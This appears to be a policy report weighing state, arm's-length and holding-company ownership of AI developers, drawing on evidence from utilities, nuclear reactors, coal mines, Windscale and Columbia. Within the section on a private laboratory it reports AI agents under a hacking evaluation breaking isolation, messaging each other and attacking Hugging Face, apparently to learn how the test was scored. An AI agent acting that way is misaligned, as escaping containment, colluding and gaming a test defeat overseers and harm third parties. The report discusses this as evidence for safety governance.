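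Governance has much less effect on a developer's access to chips. The United States controls exports of the most advanced chips, and in November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security conditions. American sanctions and export controls bar Sber from buying them. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration proposed limits on sales even to Switzerland, but the Trump administration dropped the proposal in May. In each case, relations with Washington mattered more than who appointed the developer's board. But a developer inside a defence ministry might find it harder to get a licence than a civilian company would.

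### When the cost of computing doubles

A hypothetical developer, far smaller than OpenAI, can show how the three models handle rising costs. It spends $3 billion a year, with $2 billion going to computing and $1 billion to staff, security and safety testing. In the second year, the cost of the computing it needs to keep up with its competitors doubles to $4 billion and stays there, so the developer now needs $5 billion a year.

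Suppose the ministry-run developer gets a yearly appropriation. The legislature approves $3 billion for the second year before anyone knows about the increase, and agrees to the full $5 billion a year later. The arm's-length developer gets a three-year endowment of $9 billion at the start. The holding company receives $7 billion a year in dividends from its other businesses, roughly what Indonesia's Danantara expected in its first year, and passes on whatever the developer needs.

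| Source of money | Year 1 (needs $3bn) | Year 2 (needs $5bn) | Year 3 (needs $5bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | $3bn | $3bn, short by $2bn | $5bn |
| Three-year endowment | $3bn | $5bn | $1bn, short by $4bn |
| Holding-company capital | $3bn | $5bn | $5bn |

The ministry's developer can afford only half the computing it needs in the second year and probably falls behind. It recovers in the third year if its researchers have stayed. Its managers will be tempted to move money from testing to computing during the shortfall, so the legislature should approve the testing budget separately.

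The endowment funds the arm's-length developer at full speed through the second year. By the third year, the remaining money covers only staff, security and testing, not computing. The developer's managers can foresee this a year ahead. If the release case happened late in the second year, they would want a successful launch as much as the minister did, because they would be about to ask the minister for $4 billion. The government could avoid this by promising in advance to provide extra money if an agreed index of computing costs rose above a set level.

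The holding company copes best, but the developer now takes $5 billion of the $7 billion in dividends. The treasury or the other businesses therefore get $2 billion a year less than they expected. If the cost of computing doubled again, the developer would need $9 billion, more than all the dividends. The parent would then have to borrow, sell assets or ask the finance minister for money.

### Falcon, Apertus and GigaChat

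At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are all private American companies. No state-built model is close to these models in general ability.

Falcon came closest to leading its class. Falcon 180B ranked first among open models on a widely used leaderboard when Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released it in September 2023. It had 180 billion parameters, the values set during training. The Institute then turned to smaller models that are cheaper to run. The largest Falcon 3 model, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model, released in May 2025, had 34 billion. The Institute had a short chain of command and plenty of money, and it reached the front of the open models quickly but did not stay there.

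A year after its launch, the Swiss model Apertus had passed four million downloads and found practical uses, but weaknesses on important tasks still limited its competitiveness (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). EPFL and its partners, who developed Apertus, describe it as competitive with the best open models of the same size (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and say they trained it on more than 1,000 languages. Version 1.5 added image input, step-by-step reasoning and support for longer documents.

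A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the gap in computing:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Better management could not have closed the gap in training computation between Apertus and Grok 4, which the private American company xAI released in July 2025. The first version of the larger Apertus model had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which comes to roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or some 80 times as many.

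GigaChat is more ambitious. In November 2025, Sber released a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters but uses only about 36 billion for each token to save computing. It was one of the largest open models from outside China and the United States. Sber can fund this work from its banking profits, much as a developer under a holding company could draw on other businesses, and it has millions of Russian-speaking customers. But it lacks legal access to the best chips, and GigaChat remains mainly a product for the Russian market.

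Each of these developers has a different kind of owner, and none has caught up with the leaders. Their countries also differ so much in money, chips and researchers that the ranking provides almost no evidence about governance. A comparison within China is perhaps more informative, because its state-owned and private developers work under the same government and the same American chip restrictions. The state telecoms companies train large models, but private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba make the country's best-known ones.

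### A fairer comparison

Researchers could learn more by comparing developers with similar resources. Each state developer would publish the computing, money and staff used for each model, and an outside laboratory would run the same tests on that model and on private models of the same age and training cost. If the state's model did much worse with the same computing, poor management or weak staff would be a likely reason. If it did about as well, the government would know that it needed to buy more chips rather than replace the board.

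Researchers could compare the governance models by following one developer through a change of model, as in the test for political capture. A ministry that turned its AI division into an arm's-length company would be ideal, especially if it kept records from several years before the change. They could measure how long the developer took to fill a research post or bring new chips into use, and how many senior researchers stayed for at least two years, before and after the change. They would have to follow it for longer than one electoral term, given how little the younger European agencies gained.

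Those records should include the hours of safety testing that each AI model received and how those hours changed when money was short. A developer that became faster after leaving the ministry because it tested less would count as a success in almost every performance study described here.

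## Does state ownership make dangerous work safer?

Testing an AI model takes time and money, and most of the harm from skipping a test falls on other people. A private owner who cuts a month of tests keeps the savings. A state-owned developer has no private shareholders, so supporters of public ownership expect it to take more care. Sceptics reply that state bodies have budgets and deadlines too, and that governments are reluctant to punish bodies they own. Researchers have looked for both effects in power plants, waterworks and coal mines, but not yet at an AI developer.

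### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so. The answer depends on what a contract can't specify. A government can require a private prison to have a certain number of guards, but it can't list every way the company might save money by hiring worse ones. Whoever controls the prison decides everything the contract omits. Hart and colleagues point out that regulation can be read as such a contract, so the argument also covers a private AI developer working under safety rules.

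In one model of ownership, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which lowers quality, or into improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without permission and keeps all the savings. But to get paid for an improvement, the owner has to bargain with the government and gets half its value. A public manager needs the government's permission for either change. The government could also replace the manager and keep some of the manager's ideas, which further reduces the manager's share.

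Let *e* be the effort that goes into cutting costs and *i* the effort that goes into improvements. The saving is c(e), the damage it does to quality is b(e), and the value of the improvements is β(i). The three sums are then:

benefit to society = c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

private owner's gain = c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

public manager's gain = ½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the gains that would disappear if the manager left. The private owner's sum does not include the damage, b(e).

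Suppose the service is building an AI model and the relevant quality is safety. Effort worth *x* million dollars can save 4√x million in testing costs or produce safety improvements worth 4√x million. Every dollar saved on testing destroys 75 cents' worth of safety, and λ is one half. The private owner puts $4 million of effort into cutting costs, because beyond that point another dollar of effort saves less than a dollar.

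| $ million | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| Effort on improvements | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Testing costs saved | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Safety lost | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Value of safety improvements | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Net benefit to society | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The state does better here even though its manager produces only half as much improvement. If each dollar saved destroyed only 25 cents' worth of safety, the private owner would do better, with $5 million against the state's $2.7 million. The two would do equally well if each dollar saved destroyed about 63 cents' worth.

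The argument therefore supports state ownership when cost cutting does a lot of damage and either improvements matter little or public employees are about as good at making them. Hart and colleagues think this roughly describes prisons, especially maximum-security ones, while rubbish collection is the opposite case. AI is harder to classify. Cutting tests can do great damage, but developers also need to invent better ways of testing and controlling their models, so a manager with little reason to innovate would be a problem too. The same is true of schools, where Hart and colleagues expect competition to help because parents can move their children. Competition helps less with AI because customers can tell whether a chatbot writes well, but not whether it would help a stranger make a nerve agent.

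The model assumes that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. Skipping a test on a dangerous AI system might save $1 million and lead to billions in damage, so on this point the model probably understates the case for public ownership.

The other assumption, which Hart and colleagues relax later in the paper, is that the official in charge wants what society wants. Under that assumption, a public manager who wants to skip a test must ask an official who will refuse. But in the release case, the official is the minister, who wants the launch more than anyone. If managers at an arm's-length company may keep what they save on testing and spend it on chips, they have much the same reason to cut tests as a private owner.

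Self-interested politicians may award contracts corruptly, which strengthens the case for keeping work inside the government, but they may also hand out public jobs for votes, which weakens it.

The paper's most relevant discussion may be the one about nuclear weapons. If a private company held the weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting, which might be too late. By contrast, the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. A government that owned an AI developer could likewise remove a reckless chief executive before anything went wrong, but it could also remove a careful one.

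### Public power plants and waterworks

American clean air rules apply equally to power plants owned by cities and by companies. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro used this to compare how well public and private facilities obey the law. They examined records for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and for 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Their estimates account for differences between states and years, a facility's past violations, and local income, poverty and unemployment.

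| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks clean air rules during the year | 9% more likely |
| Power plant or hospital commits a high-priority air violation | 20% more likely |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more |
| Water utility's failures to test or report properly | 29% more |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely |
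| Formal action after a water violation | Slightly less likely, not statistically significant |

The percentages make some of these gaps look larger than they are. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals had a high-priority violation in a given year, so a 20% increase is about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of facility to the air comparison, the difference between public and private ones was no longer statistically significant. They also didn't control for the age of power plants, which could matter if cities tend to own older ones.

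Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but a public agency has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. A regulator that fines the agency takes money from the public it is trying to protect, and it can't realistically close a city's only water supply. Public agencies also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of legal battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, and then Congress gave it an exemption.

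Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, whereas an AI developer would probably belong to the national government, like the Tennessee Valley Authority. That could make its regulator even more hesitant. But a regulator could block a new model without switching off the one that hospitals already use, so it wouldn't face the water inspector's dilemma. The failures to test and report are the most worrying result for AI, because a polluted river can harm water quality, but whether tests are done on time is entirely up to the managers, as it would be at an AI developer.

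These results are not an argument for selling public utilities. Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that privatisation can cause problems of its own, including a loss of accountability, and suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

A water pollution study by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson partly supports the opposite view. They followed 728 private and 1,787 government facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. Government facilities committed fewer violations after a regulator took action against them, according to *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a University of Kansas summary of the work. They did not detect a similar improvement at private facilities.

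Municipal sewage works, which made up three-quarters of the government group, broke their pollution limits more often than private facilities. But they were better at reporting violations, and regulators took action against them more often. The other 441 government facilities, including hospitals and power plants, broke their limits less often than private facilities, and regulators paid them less attention.

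So it isn't clear that public bodies generally obey safety rules less well. The two studies cover different laws and mostly different kinds of facility. In the Kansas result on enforcement, the group of 728 private facilities may also be too small to reveal a modest improvement. Even so, that result is encouraging for anyone designing a regulator for a state AI developer. Managers who gain nothing personally from breaking a rule may comply quickly once somebody raises the problem, but there is a danger that nobody will raise it.

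### Reactors run for profit

Evidence from American nuclear reactors counts against the idea that the profit motive makes dangerous work less safe. Until around 2000, the companies that owned the reactors mostly charged prices that state regulators set to cover their costs. When many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent producers, which had to earn their money at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the ones that were sold.

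Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell under the reactors' new owners. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the reactors were also producing more electricity, which might have been expected to increase these problems. Hausman (2014), a summary of the research for general readers, suggests that the new owners looked after their reactors better because a shutdown now cost them a lot of profit. The old owners had less to lose because their prices covered their costs.

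In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the unplanned emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller improvement than previously reported after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The improvement was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. This undermines the claim that competition made reactors safer, at least on this measure, but it doesn't show that competition made them more dangerous.

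The comparison has little to do with state ownership, because both groups of reactors belonged mostly to private companies. American "public utilities" serve the public, but investors own most of the large ones. The sales changed how much an owner's profits depended on running a reactor well. There were exceptions, such as two reactors that New York State's power authority sold to a private company in 2000, but two are too few to support a conclusion about ownership.

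The study's explanation is still useful for AI. Hausman thinks the improvement depended on a strict regulator that could close an unsafe plant. Without one, a profit-seeking owner could have kept running a faulty reactor. She also warns that an owner expecting to close a plant soon might skip repairs, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. An owner also has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe if it can't pay for all the damage.

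An AI regulator that could withdraw a dangerous model from sale would give a private developer a financial reason to test. A state developer funded by a grant might lose much less money from a withdrawal. The state could compensate by tying part of senior managers' pay to passing inspections, or by cutting the budget for new computing after a serious violation. Cutting the testing budget instead would make another violation more likely.

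### Coal mines that stayed in state hands

China's large state coal mines offer a more direct test, because the state owned them throughout while responsibility for them moved between levels of government. Until March 1998, a ministry in Beijing managed these mines and supervised their safety. The central government then handed both jobs to the provinces, mainly because the mines were losing money. In February 2001 it set up a national coal mine safety agency and took back safety supervision, but left management with the provinces.

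In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2017) found that death rates were higher while the provinces were in charge. The increase was larger where the official responsible for safety could more easily collude with the mines. Jia and Nie used whether the official was born in the province as a rough measure of this, reasoning that people with local ties more easily trust each other with an illegal deal.

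An earlier draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011), covers 22 provinces and 71 safety officials between 1995 and 2005. The average death rate was about 2.5 per million tonnes of coal, and provincial control raised it by roughly half that amount. During the three years of provincial control, death rates in provinces with a native official in charge of safety were about twice those in other provinces. This gap did not exist before 1998, and it disappeared after 2001.

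Higher output doesn't explain the deaths, since provinces that produced more coal tended to have lower death rates. Jia and Nie also checked whether the central government had sent native officials to provinces that were already dangerous, and found no sign of it. They argue that the deaths happened because dangerous methods were cheaper and provincial governments now received the taxes from the mines they were supposed to inspect. In October 2010, more than 30 miners died in an explosion in Henan province after managers ignored gas readings that had been above the limit for 22 hours.

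These figures don't measure bribery directly, and native officials differ from outsiders in other ways. The central government may also have tightened safety rules in 2001 for other reasons. But the timing is striking, because the provinces kept control of the mines after 2001 and lost only the job of inspecting them. A state that can't give up ownership of a dangerous business may still be able to make it safer by sending inspectors who don't answer to the people running it.

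In an AI developer, the equivalent of a bribe could be a good job later, free computing time for an official's favourite project, or a launch that suits the official's party. None of these would necessarily be illegal. Test results would also be harder to interpret. Everyone understood the provincial inspectors' gas readings, but a developer and a friendly inspector could argue for months about what a failed AI test meant.

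### The fire at Windscale

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. By 1957 the government also wanted a hydrogen bomb, and wanted to test it before an international ban on testing. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the reactors, therefore had to use them to make tritium too, although they weren't designed for it. Engineers put more of the tritium-producing material into each aluminium can and made the cans' walls thinner, which left less margin for overheating.

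The reactors' graphite cores also stored energy that could escape suddenly as heat. Operators periodically released it by heating the core, and managers had lengthened the interval between releases. Operators began a release on 7 October 1957. Temperature readings suggested that it was fading too soon, so they heated the core again, but the instruments were not in the hottest places. By 10 October the reactor was on fire. Workers put it out the next day by adding water, which could have caused an explosion, and shutting off the air.

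Filters on Windscale's chimneys caught much of the radioactive dust. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them late in construction, and people on the site called them "Cockcroft's Folly" because they seemed an expensive nuisance. A private owner watching costs might have refused to pay for them, so Windscale offers some support for public ownership, although the state had set the deadline that made the filters necessary.

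Parliament created the Authority in 1954 so that nuclear work could run more like an industry than a government department. The Authority had its own board and managers, but the government still set its production targets and wanted them met quickly. Nobody outside the Authority had the job of deciding whether the reactors were safe to run.

Parliament responded in 1959 with a law that led to the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the forerunner of today's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The new inspectors could license and close nuclear power stations, including those of the state electricity companies. But the law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the government body whose reactor had caught fire. Windscale came under licensing in 1971, when most of it passed to a new state-owned fuel company. The Authority's remaining sites were not licensed until 1990, and the atomic weapons sites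 not until 1997.

### A date on a screen saver

NASA, the American space agency, is closer to the ministry-controlled model. Its space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

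One cause was the deadline for launching an important section of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA had promised the White House and Congress that a shuttle would launch the section on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when managers chose it in 2001, but by late 2002 they needed ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day.

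NASA planned to convert *Columbia* for Space Station flights as soon as it landed, so a delay to its mission would have affected the rest of the schedule, even though the mission itself wasn't going to the Station. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had struck another shuttle during launch. Managers gave the incident a less serious label than they had given any earlier known loss of foam from that spot, and the deadline for explaining it slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there had been no undue schedule pressure. Their staff disagreed, and the Board found that the evidence supported the staff.

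After the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. The safety staff at each space centre still reported to the centre's director, who was also responsible for getting shuttles launched. An AI developer could make the same mistake by appointing a head of safety in the capital while its testers reported to the managers whose model they were testing.

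In 2003 the investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would decide whether a shuttle was ready to launch, approve any exceptions to the technical rules and determine which events counted as warnings. According to Spaceflight Now, they wanted it to have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Warwick quotes one of them, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

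The proposed authority would still have been part of NASA, so its head would have worked for the same administrator as the people running the countdown. That is a smaller change than Britain's inspectorate, but it would have applied immediately to the organisation that had the accident. An AI developer probably needs both its own engineers who can stop a launch at short notice and outsiders who can check whether those engineers are really free to do so.

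### A failure at a private laboratory

Windscale and *Columbia* show what deadlines can do inside government programmes, but not that private owners would have done better. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

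OpenAI has private investors and is not under government control, but it still failed to contain its own test. California sued the company in November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate. If Konisky and Teodoro are right about how governments regulate each other, a government would be less likely to sue a developer it owned than a private one.

### Two places to stop a dangerous project

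The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) compares several ways to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Bostrom tentatively prefers private companies that sell shares to investors around the world and work under government rules, partly because this creates what he calls a "dual veto". The company can decide that a model is too dangerous to build or sell, and if it doesn't, the government can forbid it. In a project like the Manhattan Project, the government makes both decisions.

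Bostrom offers this mainly as protection against anyone gaining extreme power through AI, but the same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose that a developer would wrongly approve one dangerous model in five, and so would a regulator. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous model gets past both of them only one time in 25:

1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25

If the two bodies always make the same mistakes, the figure goes back to one in five, and the second veto adds only paperwork. This could happen because they read the same misleading summary, or because one minister can dismiss them both. A second veto can also block more safe models. If each body independently blocks one safe model in ten, together they block almost one in five.

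Competition may also weaken a private company's veto. Bostrom acknowledges that if one company refuses to build a harmful product, a rival may build it instead. He also doubts that governments can write rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and suggests measures such as placing officials inside the company or having it meet regularly with a government task force. Officials who work beside the engineers would learn about problems sooner, but they might also start to share the engineers' enthusiasm for the next launch.

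A government project can have more than one veto, because governments contain many bodies that disagree, and some of them can't give each other orders. A state that owns its developer can recreate a second veto with a regulator, if the regulator can refuse the state in practice.

### Whether a regulator restores the second veto

An arm's-length developer has the best chance of two real vetoes, because its board and the regulator can each block a model's release and neither works for the minister. The board's veto alone isn't enough. At Windscale, the people running the reactors had adopted the government's deadline as their own. To keep the board and the regulator from making the same mistakes, different bodies should appoint them, and the regulator should run some tests itself instead of relying on the developer's results.

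Fining a state-owned developer would only move public money to the treasury, and the developer might ask for it back in the next budget. Requiring the regulator's consent before any model is released would work better. It would also reduce the reluctance that Konisky and Teodoro describe, because the regulator could block a release by withholding consent, without having to confront another part of the government.

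Under the ministry-controlled model, the minister who holds the first veto may want the launch, so nearly all the caution must come from the regulator. The regulator can provide it only if it answers to someone other than the minister. That rules out an office inside the ministry, like NASA's, and a body like the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Even Britain's nuclear inspectorate began inside the Ministry of Power, which was responsible for the country's electricity supply.

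A ministry also has the most ways around a regulator. Ministers write the bills that set the regulator's powers and can ask the legislature for an exemption, as happened with the Tellico Dam. These steps take time and attract attention, so in the release case a regulator would probably delay a launch three weeks away, but it would be less reliable against a minister with a year to prepare. The ministry model can therefore have a second veto, but it is the model most likely to lose that veto when it matters.

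Under a holding company, the developer's board, the parent company and the regulator each appear to have a veto. The parent's veto adds little if its directors know only what the developer tells them. There can also be fewer than three independent vetoes if the owner and the regulator overlap. At Indonesia's Danantara, one person had a senior role at both the owner and the regulator. China's provinces both owned and inspected mines until the central government took the inspections away from them.

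A law could prevent this under any of the three models by barring anyone from holding a post at both the regulator and the owner, and by requiring people to wait a few years before moving from one to the other. It should also give the regulator authority over both state and private developers from the start, because Britain's experience suggests that an exemption for the state's own work can last for decades.

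### Comparing the same work under different rules

Researchers could use British nuclear records to help estimate how much a regulator improves safety when the state remains the owner. Inspectors gained power over Windscale in 1971 and over the Atomic Energy Authority's other sites in 1990, and the state owned all of them throughout. Researchers could compare leaks, worker exposure and unplanned shutdowns at both groups before and after each date. If newly licensed sites improved faster than those still unlicensed, the regulator probably deserves some of the credit. However, old records may be incomplete, and managers may have started reporting more problems because they knew inspectors were coming.

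A regulator could find out whether state-owned or private AI developers are safer by running the same unannounced tests on models of similar ability from both. It would record how many dangerous faults each developer had missed, how many it had found but not reported, and how long it took to fix them. The regulator would also record how it responded to each developer, so that an auditor could check whether it was more lenient with the state-owned one.

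If a state-owned developer reported more of its faults than private developers did, and delayed more releases because of them, that would be real evidence that public ownership is safer. The evidence would be much weaker if it did so only in years without an election or a summit. We could still learn little from a few years of ordinary faults about the risk of a catastrophe, which might happen once or never. Near misses, such as a model that escaped from a test but did no damage, would be the most informative cases, but state and private developers both have strong reasons to keep them quiet.

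## Who can find out what went wrong and who answers for it?

Suppose the minister in the release case gets the model launched, and a month later thieves use the unfixed fault to empty several thousand bank accounts. The victims will ask whether anybody had tested the model, why the developer released it anyway, and what will happen to the person who made that decision. A body that can find out whether the model was tested often has no power over what happens to that person.

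Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), divides accountability into three parts. The decision-maker must supply information to a "forum", such as a parliament or a court. The forum can question the explanation and pass judgement on it. The decision-maker may then face consequences, such as a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation. This counts as accountability even if no penalty follows, as long as one is possible.

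| Who | Information | Explanation | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Can usually read the files | Questions managers and publishes findings | None directly |
| Legislature | Relies on ministers, auditors and leaks | Can summon ministers and often managers | Can cut budgets and, in a parliamentary system, remove the government |
| Court | Can order the developer to hand over documents | Can make witnesses testify | Damages, prison or a cancelled decision, if somebody brings a case |
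| Safety regulator | Can run its own tests | Can demand reasons | Can block or withdraw a model, if the law allows |
| Press | Relies on leaks and information law | Can ask, but nobody has to answer | Embarrassment |
| Staff who report wrongdoing | Know the most, and know it first | Can explain what managers left out | None, unless somebody acts on the report |

As Bovens notes, auditors and ombudsmen usually can't enforce their recommendations. They rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency. If the minister ordered the launch, enforcement depends on the person with the most reason to drop the matter.

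If a ministry runs the developer, legislators can question the minister, who can't claim that somebody else was in charge but does control the files. With an arm's-length company, the minister can truthfully tell parliament that the board decides on releases, so a committee needs its own power to summon the chair and the head of safety. If a holding company owns the developer, the minister can refer legislators to the parent company, whose directors can refer them to the developer, and both may be right. Publishing ministerial directions helps only if a minister has issued any.

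One advantage of the corporate form is that it can make the developer easier to sue. American law generally bars people from suing the federal government for negligence over decisions that involve policy judgement, which might well include a minister's decision to launch. But in 2019 the US Supreme Court let a man whose boat had hit a Tennessee Valley Authority power line pursue his claim against the Authority. It held that the bar didn't apply because Congress had set up the Authority as a corporation that people could sue. Like fines, though, damages paid by a state company come from public money.

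### What governments publish about their companies

Most governments report regularly on the companies they own, but the reports mainly cover finances. The OECD found that 34 of 53 jurisdictions publish aggregate reports, which cover many state companies at once. Twenty include all their state companies and 14 include only some. Another eight jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, have no system of aggregate reporting.

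According to the OECD, 37% of the jurisdictions that publish such reports (16 of 43) give the full range of financial and other information, though a few of the jurisdictions counted, such as Australia and Korea, keep an online inventory instead of publishing a report. All but one of the 43 disclose financial performance, but only 22 disclose whether companies are meeting their public policy objectives, which would include a developer's safety duty.

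Even a very good aggregate report comes out once a year and might give an AI developer two pages. It could show that the developer had failed four safety tests and delayed two releases, which would help legislators set the next budget but would not help anyone trying to stop a launch three weeks away.

### Somebody else to blame

Ministers have a less respectable reason to want distance from a developer: its board can take the blame. In *Autonomous Agencies, Happy Citizens?*, Overman (2017) tested whether citizens are more satisfied when governments delegate services to semi-autonomous agencies, using the European Social Survey and a survey of experts on the delegation of tax and police services in 15 countries. Overman found no support for the theories that agencies increase satisfaction by responding better to people's needs or by making the government's commitments more credible. But where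 governments had delegated tax services, dissatisfied users blamed the agency and were less dissatisfied with the government.

Comparisons of this kind can't prove that the agencies caused the difference, as Meijer notes in *The Proliferation of Autonomous Agencies* (2016), a review of Overman's doctoral dissertation. Experiments give better evidence of cause. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2015), James, Jilke and colleagues gave people in England different accounts of who ran a failing service. Participants blamed politicians less when a unit inside government was in charge than when the politicians managed the service themselves. Contracting the service to a private firm made no difference. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, contracting out did reduce blame, so the effect probably depends on the country and the service.

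*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* reports an experiment in which participants blamed people significantly less for causing harm through an intermediary than for causing it directly, even when the intermediary had no real power to change the outcome. A minister could exploit this by launching a system through a board that can be dismissed at any time, since the directors would get most of the blame if the launch went wrong. Open control by a ministry would be better than this arrangement.

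Legislators may not correct the problem. Dutch law requires regular evaluations of arm's-length public bodies, but van Thiel's *Blame avoidance, scapegoats and spin* found that only one in seven was evaluated as often as required. The evaluations contained little hard evidence, and members of parliament seldom used them in debates. According to Meijer, Overman's dissertation found that governments that delegated more had not systematically added audits and sanctions to compensate.

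Tax offices are an imperfect guide to AI developers because a late refund annoys one household, while an AI accident that emptied thousands of bank accounts would lead the news for weeks. Voters might well blame the government for such an accident, whoever ran the developer. Blame-shifting can also be good for safety. A minister may accept a delay more readily if they can tell the summit's disappointed guests that the board insisted on ten more weeks.

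A founding law could limit the abuse by listing what each person answers for. The minister would answer for the mandate, the budget and the choice of directors, and the chair for releases. A minister who dismissed a director in the weeks before a launch would answer for that launch too.

### Coal mine accidents in Chinese newspapers

A government that also controls the press has another way to avoid blame. *News Content in Government-Controlled Media* (Chen, Egorov and colleagues, 2019), a self-described preliminary draft, examines how Chinese newspapers covered 80 coal mine accidents between 2000 and 2018 that each killed at least 30 people. It uses 31,249 articles from 684 regional newspapers. The state owns all these papers, but the Communist Party manages some directly and leaves others, mostly evening and metro papers, relatively free to run themselves.

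Chen and colleagues compared accidents in a newspaper's own province with accidents elsewhere. They also compared mines owned by the central government with all other mines, including private mines and those owned by lower levels of government. They focused on the period after June 2007, when new rules increased central scrutiny of large accidents and made them more embarrassing for officials.

By the paper's interpretation of its estimates, in the first week after an accident, a Party newspaper published about 1.2 more articles about an accident at a local mine in the "other" group than about one in another province. If the central government owned the local mine, the increase was only about 0.5. The more independent newspapers published about 0.7 more articles on local accidents, and mine ownership made no significant difference. Before the 2007 rules, the two kinds of newspaper behaved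 alike. The estimates come from Poisson regression, which normally gives proportional changes rather than numbers of articles, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size.

The Party newspapers covered accidents at the central government's mines about as much as the independent papers did, but wrote a good deal more about accidents at other local mines. Chen and colleagues interpret this as distraction, a way of making the state's own failures look ordinary. They did not find newspapers changing basic facts such as the number of deaths. The study is therefore better evidence that an owner with power over the press can distract from a failure than that it can hide one completely.

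An AI developer could hide a failure more easily than a mine could, because a whole town knows when miners don't come home, but nobody outside the developer sees a failed test. A democratic government can't tell newspapers what to print, but many people may ask its chatbot what went wrong. If the chatbot described accidents at private laboratories at length and its own developer's accidents in a sentence, its coverage would be much like that of the Party newspapers. Outside researchers could check for this by asking the chatbot about both kinds of accident.

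### What the law lets a developer keep secret

State ownership lets a government classify more information. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. That usually excludes a private laboratory's own test results, but it would cover a state developer's. Officials must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The order forbids them to classify information just to conceal an error or avoid embarrassment, but the officials who apply that rule may have made the error themselves.

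Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed description of an unfixed fault could help criminals exploit it. This reason mostly disappears once engineers have fixed the fault and the old version is out of use, so it justifies keeping the details secret for a few months rather than 25 years.

A state developer could withhold much of the rest as commercially confidential. Freedom of information laws usually let officials withhold trade secrets and sensitive business information. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that officials can withhold a company's confidential information without showing that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. British officials must weigh commercial interests against the public interest in disclosure. A state developer has a fair case for keeping its training methods secret, since rivals could copy them. Its case for keeping a failed test secret is much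 weaker, because the main commercial damage would come from customers learning that the product was unsafe.

Whether information law applies to the developer at all can depend on its legal form:

- American law covers corporations that the federal government controls, but not private companies in which it merely holds a small stake.
- British law covers companies that the public sector wholly owns. Selling even 1% of a developer to private investors could take it outside the law, unless the government added it by name.
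- Norwegian law covers most companies in which the state has a majority of the votes, but exempts those that mainly compete with private firms on equal terms.

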